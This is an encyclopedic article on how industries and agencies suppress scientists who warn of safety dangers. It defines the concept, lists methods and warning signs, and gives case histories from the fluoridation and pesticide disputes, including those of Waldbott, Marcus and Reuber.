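# Suppression of Safety Dissent in Industry and Technology Companies

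## What suppression of dissent is and how it is recognised

Suppression of dissent is action by a powerful group, or on its behalf, to stop or penalise speech or research that threatens it, without physical violence. In industry and technology companies, the speech is usually a warning from a scientist, engineer or doctor that a product is dangerous. In *Suppression of Dissent* (2012), the Australian social scientist Brian Martin found many cases among critics of nuclear power, forestry, fluoridation and pesticides, but few in car safety. Explaining why some industries punish experts who warn of danger while others seem not to first requires a way to recognise suppression, because organisations also dismiss people for bad work, and managers who act against a critic nearly always give bad work or bad character as the reason.

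### Definition and related terms

Suppression of dissent occurs when someone says, publishes or investigates something that threatens a powerful group, and the group or its supporters try to stop the activity or attack the person because of it. Martin (1996), in *Critics of pesticides*, counts research and teaching as speech for this purpose. The group is typically a corporation, a government or a profession, but trade unions, churches and environmental organisations can also suppress dissent.

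Scholars disagree about what makes a response to dissent wrongful. *Suppression of Environmental Science*, by the legal scholar Robert Kuehn (2004), cites a definition based on motive from the International Society of Environmental Epidemiologists, which describes suppression as obstructing research for reasons other than its scientific validity. *Suppression and dissent in science*, by Jason Delborne (2016), defines suppression by conduct, as attempts to silence or discredit a scientist that break the accepted norms of science. Both definitions are hard to apply because motives are hidden and the two sides in a controversy often disagree about the norms.

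Four other terms overlap with suppression. An invented company that sells a roofing sealant can illustrate them.

- Whistleblowing is disclosure by a current or former member of an organisation of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. A chemist at the sealant company sends its unpublished toxicity results to the regulator. If the company then withdraws the product and promotes the chemist, there has been whistleblowing and no suppression.
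- Censorship is control over what a person may publish, and it is only one method of suppression. The company's lawyers cut the paragraph on liver damage from the chemist's conference paper.
- Repression involves physical violence. The company pays two men to beat the chemist in the car park. Kuehn puts threats of violence under this heading too.
- Self-censorship means staying silent, or avoiding a line of research, because of the expected consequences. A colleague who has watched all this drops a planned study of the sealant and tells nobody why.

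Suppression also affects people who are not whistleblowers. Suppose a university toxicologist with no tie to the company publishes the same finding, and a company vice-president calls the dean, who then lets the toxicologist's contract lapse. The toxicologist revealed nothing about an employer, so the usual definition of whistleblowing does not fit. Martin prefers the wider concept of suppression partly for this reason, and partly because research on whistleblowing tends to focus on the individual and neglect the group acting against them. Retaliation, the usual term in law and surveys, means a penalty for raising a concern, so it excludes cases where a funder blocks a scientist's study before there is any concern to raise.

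Self-censorship is the hardest of these to observe, but researchers have documented some of it. Delborne cites interviews by the sociologist Joanna Kempner with thirty scientists whose federally funded research had come under political attack in the United States. After the attacks, half removed controversial words from their grant proposals, and about a quarter gave up controversial topics.

### Methods and the evidence they leave

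The usual methods of suppressing dissent include blocking a paper, an appointment, a promotion or a grant. Employers can also reprimand, transfer or dismiss critics, and opponents can sue them, spread rumours about them or blacklist them. In *Suppressing Research Data* (1999), Martin sorts these methods by the stage of research they affect. A funder can refuse money, so the data are never produced. An employer can keep finished results secret. A company can threaten to sue over publication, as the Mt Lyell mining company did when Alexandra de Blas, a student at the University of Tasmania, wrote a thesis on the environmental impact of its operations. A superior can edit unwelcome findings out of a report.

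A single case may involve several methods of suppression, one after another. David Kern, a physician on the staff of a Rhode Island hospital and of Brown University, was a consultant to a company that made textile flock when, in the mid-1990s, he found an uncommon lung disease in some of its workers. According to Kuehn, the company asked Kern not to submit a summary of the findings to a conference, citing a trade secrets agreement he had signed a year before the investigation. The hospital and university also pressed him to withdraw the paper because they judged the risk of a lawsuit too high, a real concern but one unrelated to whether the workers were ill. Kern disguised the plant's identity and presented the paper. The hospital and university later closed his occupational health programme and told him that they would not renew his contract.

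The sociologist David Hess (2024) made a more systematic count in *Scientists, censorship, and suppression*. Hess gathered 44 episodes of suppression in the United States between 1981 and 2016, half concerning toxic chemicals and half climate change. Many involved more than one method.

| Method | Episodes in Hess's sample of 44 | What an outsider can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation of scientific misconduct | 22 | The charge and any formal finding |
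| Dismissal, demotion or loss of employment, or the threat of it | 18 | Dates, stated reasons, earlier appraisals |
| Attacks in the press | 18 | The articles themselves |
| Censorship by the employer | 15 | Little, unless drafts or emails come out |
| Demands for records, or theft of them | 12 | Formal requests and court papers |
| Lawsuit or threat of one | 9 | Court papers; a private threat may leave nothing |
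| Loss of funding or threat of it | 4 | Little, since most refusals have ordinary reasons |

The low figure for funding is weak evidence that funders rarely punish critics. Funders often turn down good applications, and editors turn down good papers, so a refusal meant to punish a critic looks like any other. Martin reports that many critics of pesticides fear for their grants, although few documented cases exist. Suppression through editing inside an organisation is just as hard to recognise. Martin records that when critics alleged that a Western Australian government department had censored papers on forestry, the official reply was that the editing was peer review. Most scientists in such organisations accept the rule that superiors approve their reports, and have no reason to expose how it works.

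Hess also included only well-documented cases in which the scientist fought back, and left out sceptics and industry-funded scientists, who can also be suppressed. The study grouped the scientists' workplaces into government agencies, universities and independent institutes, with no category for company staff. This gap matters when comparing industries, because an industry with no known cases may have tolerant managers or employees who say nothing because they know what would happen to them.

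### Signs of suppression and how they mislead

No single sign is conclusive. The best-known test is the double-standard test, which compares the treatment of a dissenter with that of colleagues who had a similar record but did not dissent. Kuehn recounts the case of Omar Shafey, an epidemiologist at the Florida Department of Health who refused to alter a report that recommended an end to aerial spraying of the pesticide malathion. The department then audited his travel records at length, found a possible overcharge of $12.50 and an email that it considered inappropriate, and fired him. Such a thorough search would find faults in most people's travel claims, so a fair comparison requires knowing what an equally thorough audit of Shafey's colleagues would have found. Outsiders seldom have that information. The test is also hard to apply to senior specialists, who may have no close peers.

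American employment law contains much the same test. *EEOC Issues Final Guidance on Retaliation in the Workplace*, by the law firm Taft, summarises guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. Under that guidance, evidence of retaliation includes an employer treating similar employees better when they had not complained. *10 things you need to know about EEOC's new retaliation guidance*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists facts that may defeat a claim, including poor performance, misconduct and downsizing.

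A sincere dissenter may also have given the company other grounds for dismissal. Suppose an engineer warns about faulty brakes but has also been padding expenses. The EEOC's *retaliation guidance* distinguishes two standards of causation for such cases. Under the "but-for" standard, which applies to private employers, the engineer must show that the company would not have imposed the penalty without the complaint. If it would have fired anyone for those expenses, the claim fails, even if the managers were glad to have a reason. Under the "motivating factor" standard, which applies to some claims against federal employers, it can be enough that the complaint played a part. Much of the argument over a disputed dismissal is about which of these tests to apply.

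Another warning sign is a complaint to a scientist's boss instead of a reply to the scientist's argument. Kuehn quotes Martin as saying that a letter to a journal is an accepted way to disagree with a scientist, while a letter to an employer or funder that attacks the scientist's right to speak looks like pressure. In one case, James Zahn, a researcher at the US Department of Agriculture, found antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the air from pig farms. After a representative of pork producers questioned his planned appearance before a local board of health, Zahn's supervisors repeatedly stopped him from presenting the results.

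But an employer is also the proper place to report faked data. Herbert Needleman's research linked low levels of lead to harm in children's intelligence and behaviour. An expert committee for the US Environmental Protection Agency examined his work and rejected the lead industry's complaints of misconduct. Years later two scientists, with a law firm that had previously represented lead companies, filed new charges. Investigators cleared Needleman again. Kuehn says the dispute took more than fifteen years. The accusers defended their conduct in an article titled *On Being a Whistleblower*. Both sides could claim to be the ones who had spoken up, and only examining the data could show which side was right.

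Departures from an organisation's own procedures also suggest suppression. The Environmental Protection Agency denied a promotion to its scientist David Lewis, who had challenged the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land, after it applied ethics rules about the print size of a disclaimer. Department of Labor investigators found that the agency had applied the rules in a discriminatory way and had acted unlawfully. Irregular procedure can also result from haste, or from a personnel office that is careless with everyone. Delborne adds that the rule itself may be disputed. If an editor rejects a paper that the referees liked, one has to ask whether editors should have that power before calling the rejection suppression. Correct procedure is only weak evidence that no suppression occurred. In *Breaking the siege* (2012), Martin includes official processes among the means attackers use to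 make their actions appear just.

Suspicion of retaliation often begins with timing. In 1989 Myron Mehlman, the director of toxicology at Mobil, told managers in Japan that petrol sold by the company's subsidiary there contained too much benzene. Mobil fired him as soon as he returned to the United States, and accused him of using company staff and supplies for his wife's publishing business. A jury found that the accusation was a pretext, a legitimate-sounding reason that hides the real cause of a penalty, and Mehlman recovered about $7 million. Timing alone would have been weaker evidence, because an employee who expects to be fired may raise a concern first for protection. The manual for whistleblower investigators at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, therefore requires four elements: a protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action and a link between them. Knowledge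 is easy to overlook, but managers cannot punish someone for a warning they have not heard about. The investigators then test the employer's defence.

The last sign is a pattern of similar cases. Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, reasons that chance or a clash of personalities may explain one or two attacks in a field, but that systematic discrimination becomes more plausible as the number grows. The weakness of this sign is that people who collect cases look for attacks on critics and seldom count the critics who were left alone. In 1996 Martin, then president of Whistleblowers Australia, acknowledged that no controlled studies existed and that the work was partisan, but argued that accepting the official explanation is partisan too. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it does not replace a comparison between critics who were attacked and critics who were not.

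These signs can appear without anyone acting in bad faith. Martin advises readers to assume that the managers responsible sincerely believe the dissenter is incompetent or disloyal. He also grants that some dissenters are quite nasty, so it is useful to check whether equally unpleasant colleagues kept their jobs.

### Suppression and being right

Suppression of a critic does not show that the critic is right. Delborne gives the example of parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. Sociologists found that parapsychologists widely met double standards when they sought publication, funding and scientific standing. Those double standards are not evidence for telepathy, and scientists may have good reason to demand stronger evidence for a claim that would overturn much of what they know. Early research on the dangers of smoking was correct, and it also met organised resistance, largely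 from scientists with tobacco funding.

Suppression can also come from outside the scientific mainstream. A lawyer for Stanley Pons, a proponent of cold fusion, threatened legal action against the physicist Michael Salamon, whose study in *Nature* had cast doubt on some of Pons's claims. The lawyer dropped the threat after other scientists protested, according to Kuehn.

Suppression can weaken the evidence outsiders rely on. Martin argues that where suppression is common, a survey of leading journals or senior scientists is no longer a reliable guide to informed opinion, because some people who would have disagreed have left the field or kept quiet. This is a reason to examine the critic's data more closely, but not to assume that the majority is wrong.

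### The two conditions

Martin offered one possible explanation for the uneven record, based on two conditions. The first is an expertise monopoly, in which nearly all the technical experts people trust work for one interest group or agree with it. The second is public challenge, meaning organised or widespread outside pressure on an industry from campaigners, the press, voters or legislators. Martin predicts that suppression will be most common where both conditions are present, and that its main targets will be counter-experts, people with recognised technical credentials who publicly dispute an industry's safety claims.

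## Fluoridation since 1950: dentists' organisations and their scientific critics

Fluoridation is the addition of fluoride to public drinking water to reduce tooth decay. For many years the usual dose was about one milligram per litre, but American health officials now recommend 0.7. The idea came from the effects of naturally occurring fluoride. In the early 1900s Frederick McKay, a dentist in Colorado Springs, noticed brown stains on many residents' teeth, according to the American Dental Association's *History of Water Fluoridation* (2025). Researchers later traced the stains to fluoride in the water and found that the stained teeth seldom decayed.

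Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first American city to add fluoride to its water on 25 January 1945, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Newburgh, New York, began the same year while nearby Kingston did not, and the state compared the two cities for ten years. The US Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation in 1950, before the comparison was finished, and promoted it heavily from then on, with strong support from the American Dental Association. Many citizens objected from the start, but few dentists, doctors or scientists openly joined them. Martin argues that those few were disproportionately important because they turned apparent unanimity among experts into a dispute.

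### What dentists had at stake

Martin points out that there were already more dental problems than dentists could treat, so less decay was unlikely to hurt their business. In his view, the profession's main interest in fluoridation was status. People associated dentistry with mechanical work such as filling teeth. Because the case for fluoridation rested on epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, promoting it could raise dentists' scientific standing. Several prominent dental researchers also built their reputations on fluoridation.

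Martin supports this with a comparison between countries. Fluoridation spread furthest in the English-speaking countries, where dentists had the most control over entry to their profession. Many European governments decided against it even though their dentists were in favour, which suggests that states had no strong interest of their own in fluoridation. The evidence that industry drove fluoridation is weaker than many opponents believe. In *Science policy*, Martin (1986) still described aluminium companies, which produce fluoride waste, and makers of sugary food as acting behind the scenes. By 1999 he found little evidence that aluminium or toothpaste companies had directly promoted fluoridation, though some money had come from the sugary food industry. Nearly all the attacks on critics came from the dental profession or its allies in government.

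This comparison identifies who promoted fluoridation, but their motives are harder to establish. A dentist who wanted to spare children toothache would have behaved much like one who wanted prestige. The commitment of the institutions is better documented. *Voices of opposition have been suppressed since early days of fluoridation*, in Chemical & Engineering News (1988), pointed out that the Public Health Service was the main funder of fluoride research and, from June 1950, also the official promoter of fluoridation. Evidence of harm would therefore have embarrassed the research's main funder. In 1979 an American Dental Association policy paper described dentists who took no part in promoting fluoridation as neglecting their professional responsibility.

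### George Waldbott and the dossier

George Waldbott founded and ran allergy clinics in four Detroit hospitals and published hundreds of scientific papers. From the late 1950s through the 1970s he was the leading scientific opponent of fluoridation in the United States. He studied patients he believed had reacted badly to fluoride, testified at many inquiries and wrote books on the subject.

Certain journals routinely rejected Waldbott's papers on the hazards of fluoride. According to Martin, Waldbott had reason to believe that their editors were in contact with the Public Health Service about him. That account comes from Waldbott's own writing, and the rejections alone prove little. Supporters of fluoridation had scientific objections to his work. In 1954 a researcher at the National Institute of Dental Research wrote a critique listing six alleged misrepresentations of the literature.

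The American Dental Association's dossier on opponents of fluoridation did Waldbott more damage. Some of the material in his entry came from a German supporter of fluoridation who visited him, misled him about the purpose of the visit and gained access to his patient files. The visitor then described what he had seen in a letter to a leading American advocate of fluoridation. This was evidently the letter by Heinrich Hornung, a West German health officer, that the association published in its journal in 1956. Chemical & Engineering News found several untrue statements in it, including the charge that Waldbott had gathered his evidence on patients' reactions only through questionnaires, which would have meant that an allergist had diagnosed people without examining them.

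The association later printed Waldbott's reply, so readers of the journal could compare the two accounts. But it had also issued a news release based on the letter. It never corrected the release, which people were still quoting in 1985.

The association's Bureau of Public Information then put extracts from the letter into its dossier, a long alphabetical directory of opponents compiled from letters, newspaper articles and other material. The association published the dossier in its journal in November 1962 and again in 1965, for supporters to use in local referenda. It listed reputable scientists alongside convicted felons, food faddists and the Ku Klux Klan. Many of these opponents were easy to ridicule, and a local official who looked up Waldbott would find him listed with them. His credentials would normally have earned him a hearing, but the list made anyone who opposed fluoridation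 look like a crank. Advocates circulated it across the country and abroad, and used it against Waldbott wherever he went. Chemical & Engineering News concluded that once they had successfully labelled him an opponent of fluoridation, most doctors and scientists ignored his work.

The American Dental Association now objects to guilt by association when its opponents use it. Its handbook *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) gives the example of opponents reminding people that doctors and dentists once posed for cigarette advertisements.

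### Other critics and the journals

Martin collected many shorter cases. A dental society in Worcester, Massachusetts, expelled Max Ginns in 1961 after he circulated a petition of dentists and doctors against fluoridation. In the Netherlands, Mien Bulthuis wrote a dissertation on how fluoride inhibits the enzyme cholinesterase. The Chief Inspector of Health pressed the country's health board to stop the dissertation's publication because it might add to public concern. John Colquhoun, the principal dental officer in Auckland, New Zealand, received a formal warning to keep to official policy after he spoke publicly about small children swallowing toothpaste. In 1982 his department refused to let him publish a report that found no benefit from fluoridation in New Zealand.

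Martin's accounts of Ginns, Bulthuis and the warning to Colquhoun are based on books or papers by opponents of fluoridation, including Colquhoun. None of the accounts includes the other side's version, so it is hard to tell, for instance, whether the Worcester society had another complaint against Ginns.

The letters from journal editors are stronger evidence because they give the reasons for rejection. In 1974 an American Medical Association journal turned down a paper by Sohan Manocha and Harold Warner on enzyme changes in monkeys that drank fluoridated water. One reviewer had advised against publishing it at that time because the subject was sensitive and opponents of fluoridation might use it. After the National Institute of Dental Research warned the head of their department that the results would harm the cause of fluoridation, he told them not to submit the paper to any other American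 journal. In 1984 the editor of the *New York State Dental Journal* told the dental surgeon Geoffrey Smith that his paper was not appropriate at that time because opposition had "become virulent again". Both papers later appeared in British journals. They may also have had scientific faults, but the reviewer and the editor gave their likely political use as a reason not to publish them.

Some supporters of fluoridation also thought the profession had gone too far. Zev Remba, an editor at the magazine of the Academy of General Dentistry, wrote in 1987 that organised dentistry had lost its objectivity on fluoridation. Edward Groth, who examined the controversy for a doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1973, concluded that most reviews of the research were written to promote fluoridation. He found several reviews by opponents equally biased.

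### William Marcus and Phyllis Mullenix

The best-documented American case involves William Marcus, a toxicologist who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency for about eighteen years. On 1 May 1990 he wrote a memo warning that fluoride might harm the public and criticising a draft report that the agency was considering using to regulate fluoride. When managers seemed to ignore the memo, he gave it to a colleague and union representative, who released it to the press. That July, a television documentary used it to contradict the director of the agency's drinking water office. Marcus's supervisors then required weekly reports from him, withdrew their approval of his paid work as an expert witness and forbade him to work on fluoride during office hours. The agency dismissed him in May 1992.

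The EPA said that it had fired Marcus for what its inspector general found when investigating his outside work, including conflicts of interest and false records of leave. This argument had substance, because the investigation had begun in 1988, two years before the memo, after lawyers for a pesticide manufacturer complained that he had used confidential information in court.

In *Marcus v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), U.S. Department of Labor administrative law judge David Clarke rejected three of the four charges. Federal prosecutors had already examined the leave records. Marcus had failed to take leave for one of the 22 days on which they knew he had testified. Clarke upheld the conflict-of-interest charge because Marcus had called himself "Chief Toxicologist" and had testified for pay on matters too close to his official duties.

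Clarke then compared Marcus's dismissal with the agency's treatment of other employees, as the double-standard test requires. The agency had suspended one employee for fifteen days over a conflict of interest and another for seven days for altering timecards and forging signatures. There was no evidence that it had dismissed anyone for similar offences, apart from new staff on probation. The investigation also looked suspicious. It had been dormant for six months before October 1990, when the investigators discussed the fluoride controversy with Marcus's managers. After that they were active every month, and they later shredded their interview notes. Clarke concluded that the agency's stated reasons were a pretext and recommended reinstatement, back pay and $50,000 in compensation. Secretary of Labor Robert Reich adopted Clarke's findings in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Marcus v. United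 States Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) and ordered the agency to reinstate Marcus. In 1998 another judge recommended a finding that the agency had broken whistleblower law again by "badmouthing" him, according to the Nuclear & Environmental Digest.

Marcus's case is therefore strong evidence of retaliation, even though he had broken some rules. It is weaker evidence for Martin's account of dental status, because the employer was a regulator defending its own policy. Clarke also did not need to decide whether the memo was right about fluoride.

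The evidence on Phyllis Mullenix is much thinner. She headed toxicology at the Forsyth Dental Center in Boston and found that low doses of fluoride affected the central nervous system. The journalist Christopher Bryson (2017) says that Forsyth fired her and that her industry funding ended. His account appears in *16. Hurricane Creek The People Rule*, an online copy of part of his book *The Fluoride Deception*. It does not give Forsyth's reasons, and no published judgment appears to have tested it.

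### The defenders' case

Tooth decay was a serious problem when fluoridation began. More than 15 per cent of American recruits in the Second World War failed to qualify for the army because they lacked six pairs of opposing teeth, according to The Nation's Health. The Gotham Center's *Fluoride in the Water and the Paranoid Style in New York* reports that after ten years, children in Newburgh had 60 per cent fewer decayed permanent teeth than children in Kingston, and that the state found no meaningful difference in cancer, heart disease, kidney disease or complications of childbirth.

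The benefit claimed today is smaller than the earlier figure of 60 per cent less decay. A witness who opposed a fluoride bill before the North Dakota Legislature in 2025 cited the dental association's figure of at least 25 per cent. The drop is plausible because most people now also get fluoride from toothpaste. Distillations, a history of science magazine, notes that the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization are among the bodies that regard fluoridation as safe.

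If fluoridation's defenders are right, a town that rejects it because of a false alarm leaves its children with more tooth decay, and this is their best reason for keeping track of opponents. John Small, who kept files on opponents at the National Institute of Dental Research, told Chemical & Engineering News that they were campaigning all over the country and that his institute had to know what they were doing. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called this monitoring a witch-hunt. The American Dental Association accuses opponents of using scare tactics, half-truths and selective reporting of studies. One reader complained in the magazine's letters section that its 1988 report had given equal time to unequal sides, as television does.

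Defenders have also answered critics with ordinary scientific criticism. After Colquhoun published a paper against fluoridation, the association asked two dental researchers to critique it. One, Horowitz, objected that the journal had no dentists on its boards and that nearly all its articles seemed to be opinion pieces without data. The association had an interest in the outcome, but Colquhoun could read the criticism and reply, whereas Waldbott could not reply to people who knew him only from the news release or the dossier.

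### The evidence and policy in 2026

The main scientific dispute is now about children's intelligence, and the evidence varies with the dose. In 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that assesses chemical hazards, concluded with moderate confidence that higher fluoride exposure, such as from water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, is associated with lower IQ in children. The EPA's legal limit is 4 milligrams per litre. The programme found insufficient evidence about the 0.7 milligrams per litre recommended for fluoridation and called for more research. The American Academy of Pediatrics is among those who question the programme's review, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

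In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ, and ordered the EPA to begin regulating it. Regulators usually want people's exposure to stay well below the level at which harm appears, and Chen judged this margin too small. He did not find it proven that fluoridated water has lowered children's IQ.

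The review and the ruling do not vindicate the early critics as a group, because only Mullenix's work on the nervous system is close to the present question. Waldbott wrote about patients who reacted badly to fluoride, and Marcus was worried about cancer. Even proof that 0.7 milligrams is harmless would not excuse the dental association's treatment of Waldbott. The association spread false statements about how he worked and did not correct its news release.

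The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside Chen's order on 21 May 2026, in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), because Chen had insisted on waiting for new evidence that neither side had asked him to consider. The court did not rule on the science. It sent the case back to be decided only on the record of the first trial, which ended in 2020, so Chen may not use the final toxicology review, according to E&E News's *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs had until 18 October to seek a further appeal.

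While the EPA fought the order in court, it also began its own review of fluoride. In summer 2026 it published the protocol for a new toxicity assessment, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride Under The Safe Drinking Water Act*. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. They were still the only states to have done so in about July 2026, according to Yoho's *486. Fluoride update*, a blog post hostile to the practice. Dentists' organisations still influence state legislatures. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, an article in a conservative magazine that favours such bills, Terrell (2026) blames well-organised dental and public health groups for weakening or defeating them.

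## Pesticides since 1962: the chemical industry and its scientific critics

Pesticide companies had a more direct stake in safety disputes than dentists did in fluoridation, because a finding of harm could take a product off the market. They also had more influence over the research. According to Martin, company employees and consultants did a large share of the studies on pesticides, while the community groups that opposed spraying had no money for research. These groups depended on a few independent scientists, so the industry had a reason to discredit those scientists.

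### Silent Spring and the first scientific critics

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962. The book described how pesticides harmed wildlife, raised concerns about human health and helped start the modern environmental movement. Before it came out, the Velsicol Chemical Company, which made the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, wrote to her publisher, Houghton Mifflin. Velsicol alleged that the book contained inaccurate and disparaging statements, and suggested that Houghton Mifflin stop publication. Houghton Mifflin published it anyway, and the industry attacked the book in articles, speeches and press releases.

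Readers could compare these attacks with the book, whereas Velsicol wrote its letter to stop them from reading it. Carson had left her government job ten years earlier to write full time, so the company had no employer to complain to.

Scientists with university posts were more exposed. Robert Rudd of the University of California finished *Pesticides and the Living Landscape*, which raised many of the same concerns, before Carson finished her book. The University of Wisconsin sent it to 18 reviewers and did not publish it until 1964. The long review may have been ordinary caution about a contentious manuscript. Rudd lost a promotion and nearly lost his job. Martin's account of the lost promotion comes from a 1970 history of the controversy and does not give the University of California's reasons.

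The treatment of the ecologist Frank Egler is harder to defend. In 1964 he criticised pesticides in the journal *BioScience*. At its annual meeting, the Entomological Society of America, which pesticide manufacturers heavily supported, passed a resolution censuring Egler and attacking the journal for printing his article. The issue had just appeared, so many of the members present had probably not read the article.

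In 1999 Martin explained why a few academics mattered so much to the industry. Companies could dismiss campaigners without scientific training as uninformed, and ignore a critical scientist who had no public support. It was much harder to ignore them when they worked together, because the scientist supplied a technical argument and the campaigners made officials answer it. Discrediting the scientist would leave the campaigners without that argument.

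A dispute in Adelaide, Australia, supports this explanation. Several people without scientific credentials wrote to the local newspaper to criticise the state's spraying against fruit fly, and nobody attacked them. In 1971 Clyde Manwell, a professor of zoology, and his wife Ann Baker, a university tutor, sent the paper a letter of their own. Baker was not a target, but politicians denounced Manwell in the state parliament, and the department's senior professor sent the head of the university a list of charges against him. The university tried for five years to dismiss Manwell, but failed.

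### Complaints to universities and government agencies

A chemical company cannot dismiss a professor or a government scientist, but it can complain to their employer. Robert van den Bosch, an entomologist at the University of California, described many such complaints in *The Pesticide Conspiracy* (1978). When L. D. Newsom of Louisiana State University found that an insecticide no longer worked against the cotton boll weevil, the companies pressed his university to act against him. After Charles Lincoln of the University of Arkansas opposed a company's pest-control programme for cotton, the company complained to a university vice-president.

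Some of the pressure came from the industry's customers. One of van den Bosch's colleagues measured insect contamination in tomato juice, but decided not to publish the results after tomato canners complained to the university. Industry and university officials also pressured van den Bosch when he took a government contract to study the standards for insect damage to fruit and vegetables. He was therefore personally involved in the conflicts he wrote about, and Martin's summaries of his cases seldom include the universities' side.

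At the University of Delaware, where the chemical company du Pont had great influence, the administration did not obstruct academics who criticised Carson. But when two others proposed to testify at a pollution hearing and seemed likely to criticise industry, it asked them to stay away and send written comments.

Complaints worked best when the company had an ally with authority over the scientist. John Coulter, a researcher at a medical and veterinary institute in Adelaide, gave a talk about pesticides, including chlordane and heptachlor. Velsicol's Australian company complained to the institute's director, and the institute dismissed Coulter in 1980. Martin thinks cross-examination in the court case that followed showed that the charges against Coulter were specious. Universities were harder to influence because they depended less on industry, and many complaints to them failed.

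Government agencies sometimes defended pesticides more keenly than the manufacturers did. Denzel Ferguson of Mississippi State University opposed a programme to eradicate the fire ant, and the state's commissioner of agriculture and the state chemist attacked him. Van den Bosch also described censorship of scientists' manuscripts at the US Department of Agriculture. Martin concedes that in most of the documented cases the industry was involved only indirectly, if at all. Few cases come from inside the companies, where scientists expected to lose their jobs for open criticism. Telephone complaints leave no record, so the industry's share of the pressure is unknown.

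### Melvin Reuber and the malathion slides

The case of Melvin Reuber shows how a complaint passed from one institution to another. Reuber was a pathologist at the Frederick Cancer Research Center in Maryland, which Litton Bionetics ran under contract for the National Cancer Institute. He examined tissue from laboratory animals given chemicals and decided whether their tumours were malignant. He often diagnosed malignant tumours where industry scientists had seen benign ones, and in the mid-1970s his studies helped bring about bans on aldrin, dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor.

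In the late 1970s Reuber reviewed 18 of the institute's rodent studies and disagreed with 16. The number of disagreements alone does not show whether the institute's pathologists had missed many cancers or Reuber was too ready to see them. He sent copies of his papers to hundreds of people who asked for them, and wrote letters that he knew local campaigners would use. Pesticide supporters had complained to the institute about him several times.

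The complaint that led to Reuber's reprimand concerned malathion, an insecticide the institute had found not to cause cancer. Frederick's director, Michael Hanna, allowed Reuber to do outside research one day a week at another laboratory, where the institute stored its slides. Reuber re-examined the malathion slides there and concluded in a draft paper that the chemical did cause cancer. California was then planning to use malathion against an invasion of Mediterranean fruit flies. Reuber sent the draft to an environmental group there and later criticised the institute's study in a letter to Richard Rominger, the head of the state's agriculture department.

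In January 1981 Keith Maddy, a toxicologist in Rominger's department, complained to the institute that Reuber's work was damaging California's pesticide programme. One of the institute's executives, Richard Adamson, took up the matter with Hanna. The year before, Hanna had given Reuber an outstanding rating and raised his salary to $50,000. On 26 March 1981 he handed Reuber a severe letter of reprimand, with four main charges:

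- Reuber had made private research look as if the National Cancer Institute endorsed it.
- He had overstated how thoroughly he examined the malathion slides.
- He had spent too much time away from his duties at Frederick.
- He had published without going through internal review.

Hanna supported the second charge with a calculation. Reuber had told Rominger that he had examined every slide from three studies, and Hanna estimated that there were up to 24,000. At five minutes a slide, that would take 2,000 hours, or 333 working days of six hours, and the storage laboratory's records showed far less time than that. But Reuber and other pathologists said they could check most slides for the cancers in question far more quickly. At one minute a slide, the work would take 400 hours, or about 67 working days.

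But Reuber had only one day a week, so even 67 days of work would have taken him more than fifteen months, with no time for any other chemical. A federal judge heard his privacy claims against the government in a twelve-day trial and found that the evidence supported Hanna on this charge, according to the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *Reuber v. United States* (1987). The judge concluded that Reuber had either examined far fewer slides than he claimed or looked at them too quickly to support his conclusions. The judge also agreed that Reuber had spent too much time at the other laboratory.

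Hanna was wrong that the malathion paper needed internal review. Reuber admitted skipping it because he expected hostile reviewers, but the judge found that neither his contract nor the policies of Frederick and the institute required it for outside research.

The charge about endorsement was stronger. Reuber put the institute's name and Frederick's address on his malathion paper, and wrote to California officials on Frederick's stationery. One environmental group told the press that the paper was the institute's new official position, and state officials had to ask the institute whether this was true. The judge found that the address had not misled other scientists, but the evidence did support a charge of unprofessional conduct for giving the paper to laypeople who might mistake it for the institute's view.

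The appeals court later set aside all these findings. The agencies had offered to destroy their copies of the letter, so the judge had not needed to decide whether it was accurate. The findings are still the most detailed assessment of the letter by someone who heard both sides, and they make it hard to treat the whole reprimand as a pretext. But California's complaint set off the investigation, and Maddy was worried about the spraying programme as well as the institute's reputation. Applying the double-standard test would require knowing how Hanna treated other scientists who put Frederick's address on outside work.

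### The leaked letter

The industry's part in the case is clearest after the reprimand. On 13 April 1981 someone sent a copy of Hanna's letter, in a plain brown envelope, to William Hollis of the National Agricultural Chemicals Association. No court established who sent it. Hollis passed a copy to Jack Wise of the Stauffer Chemical Company, who gave copies to at least ten colleagues in the industry and used the contents to lobby an EPA official. Wise also told Catherine Cooper, editor of *Pesticide & Toxic Chemical News*, about the letter. Her newsletter printed most of the text two days after Hollis received it.

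Reuber resigned on 24 April on his doctor's advice, according to *Reuber v Food Chemical*, a 1990 appeal ruling in his libel suit against the newsletter's owner. He had still not found regular work in his field. Supporters of pesticides went on using the article against him. In 1988 Western Australia's health department reproduced it when rejecting his research on heptachlor. Hanna's calculation concerned the malathion slides, so it could not show that Reuber had been wrong about heptachlor. Officials could use the article to ignore Reuber without examining his study, as they could with the dental association's dossier on George Waldbott.

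A jury awarded Reuber $875,000 in the libel suit, and a three-judge appeals panel upheld the award in 1990. The full Fourth Circuit reversed it by seven votes to four in *Reuber v. Food Chemical News* (1991), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The majority held that Reuber had become a public figure by entering the malathion dispute, so he had to prove that Cooper knew the charges were false or had serious doubts about them. Cooper had deliberately not checked them, but the majority ruled that this was not enough, because a research director had signed the letter and Cooper had no apparent reason to distrust it.

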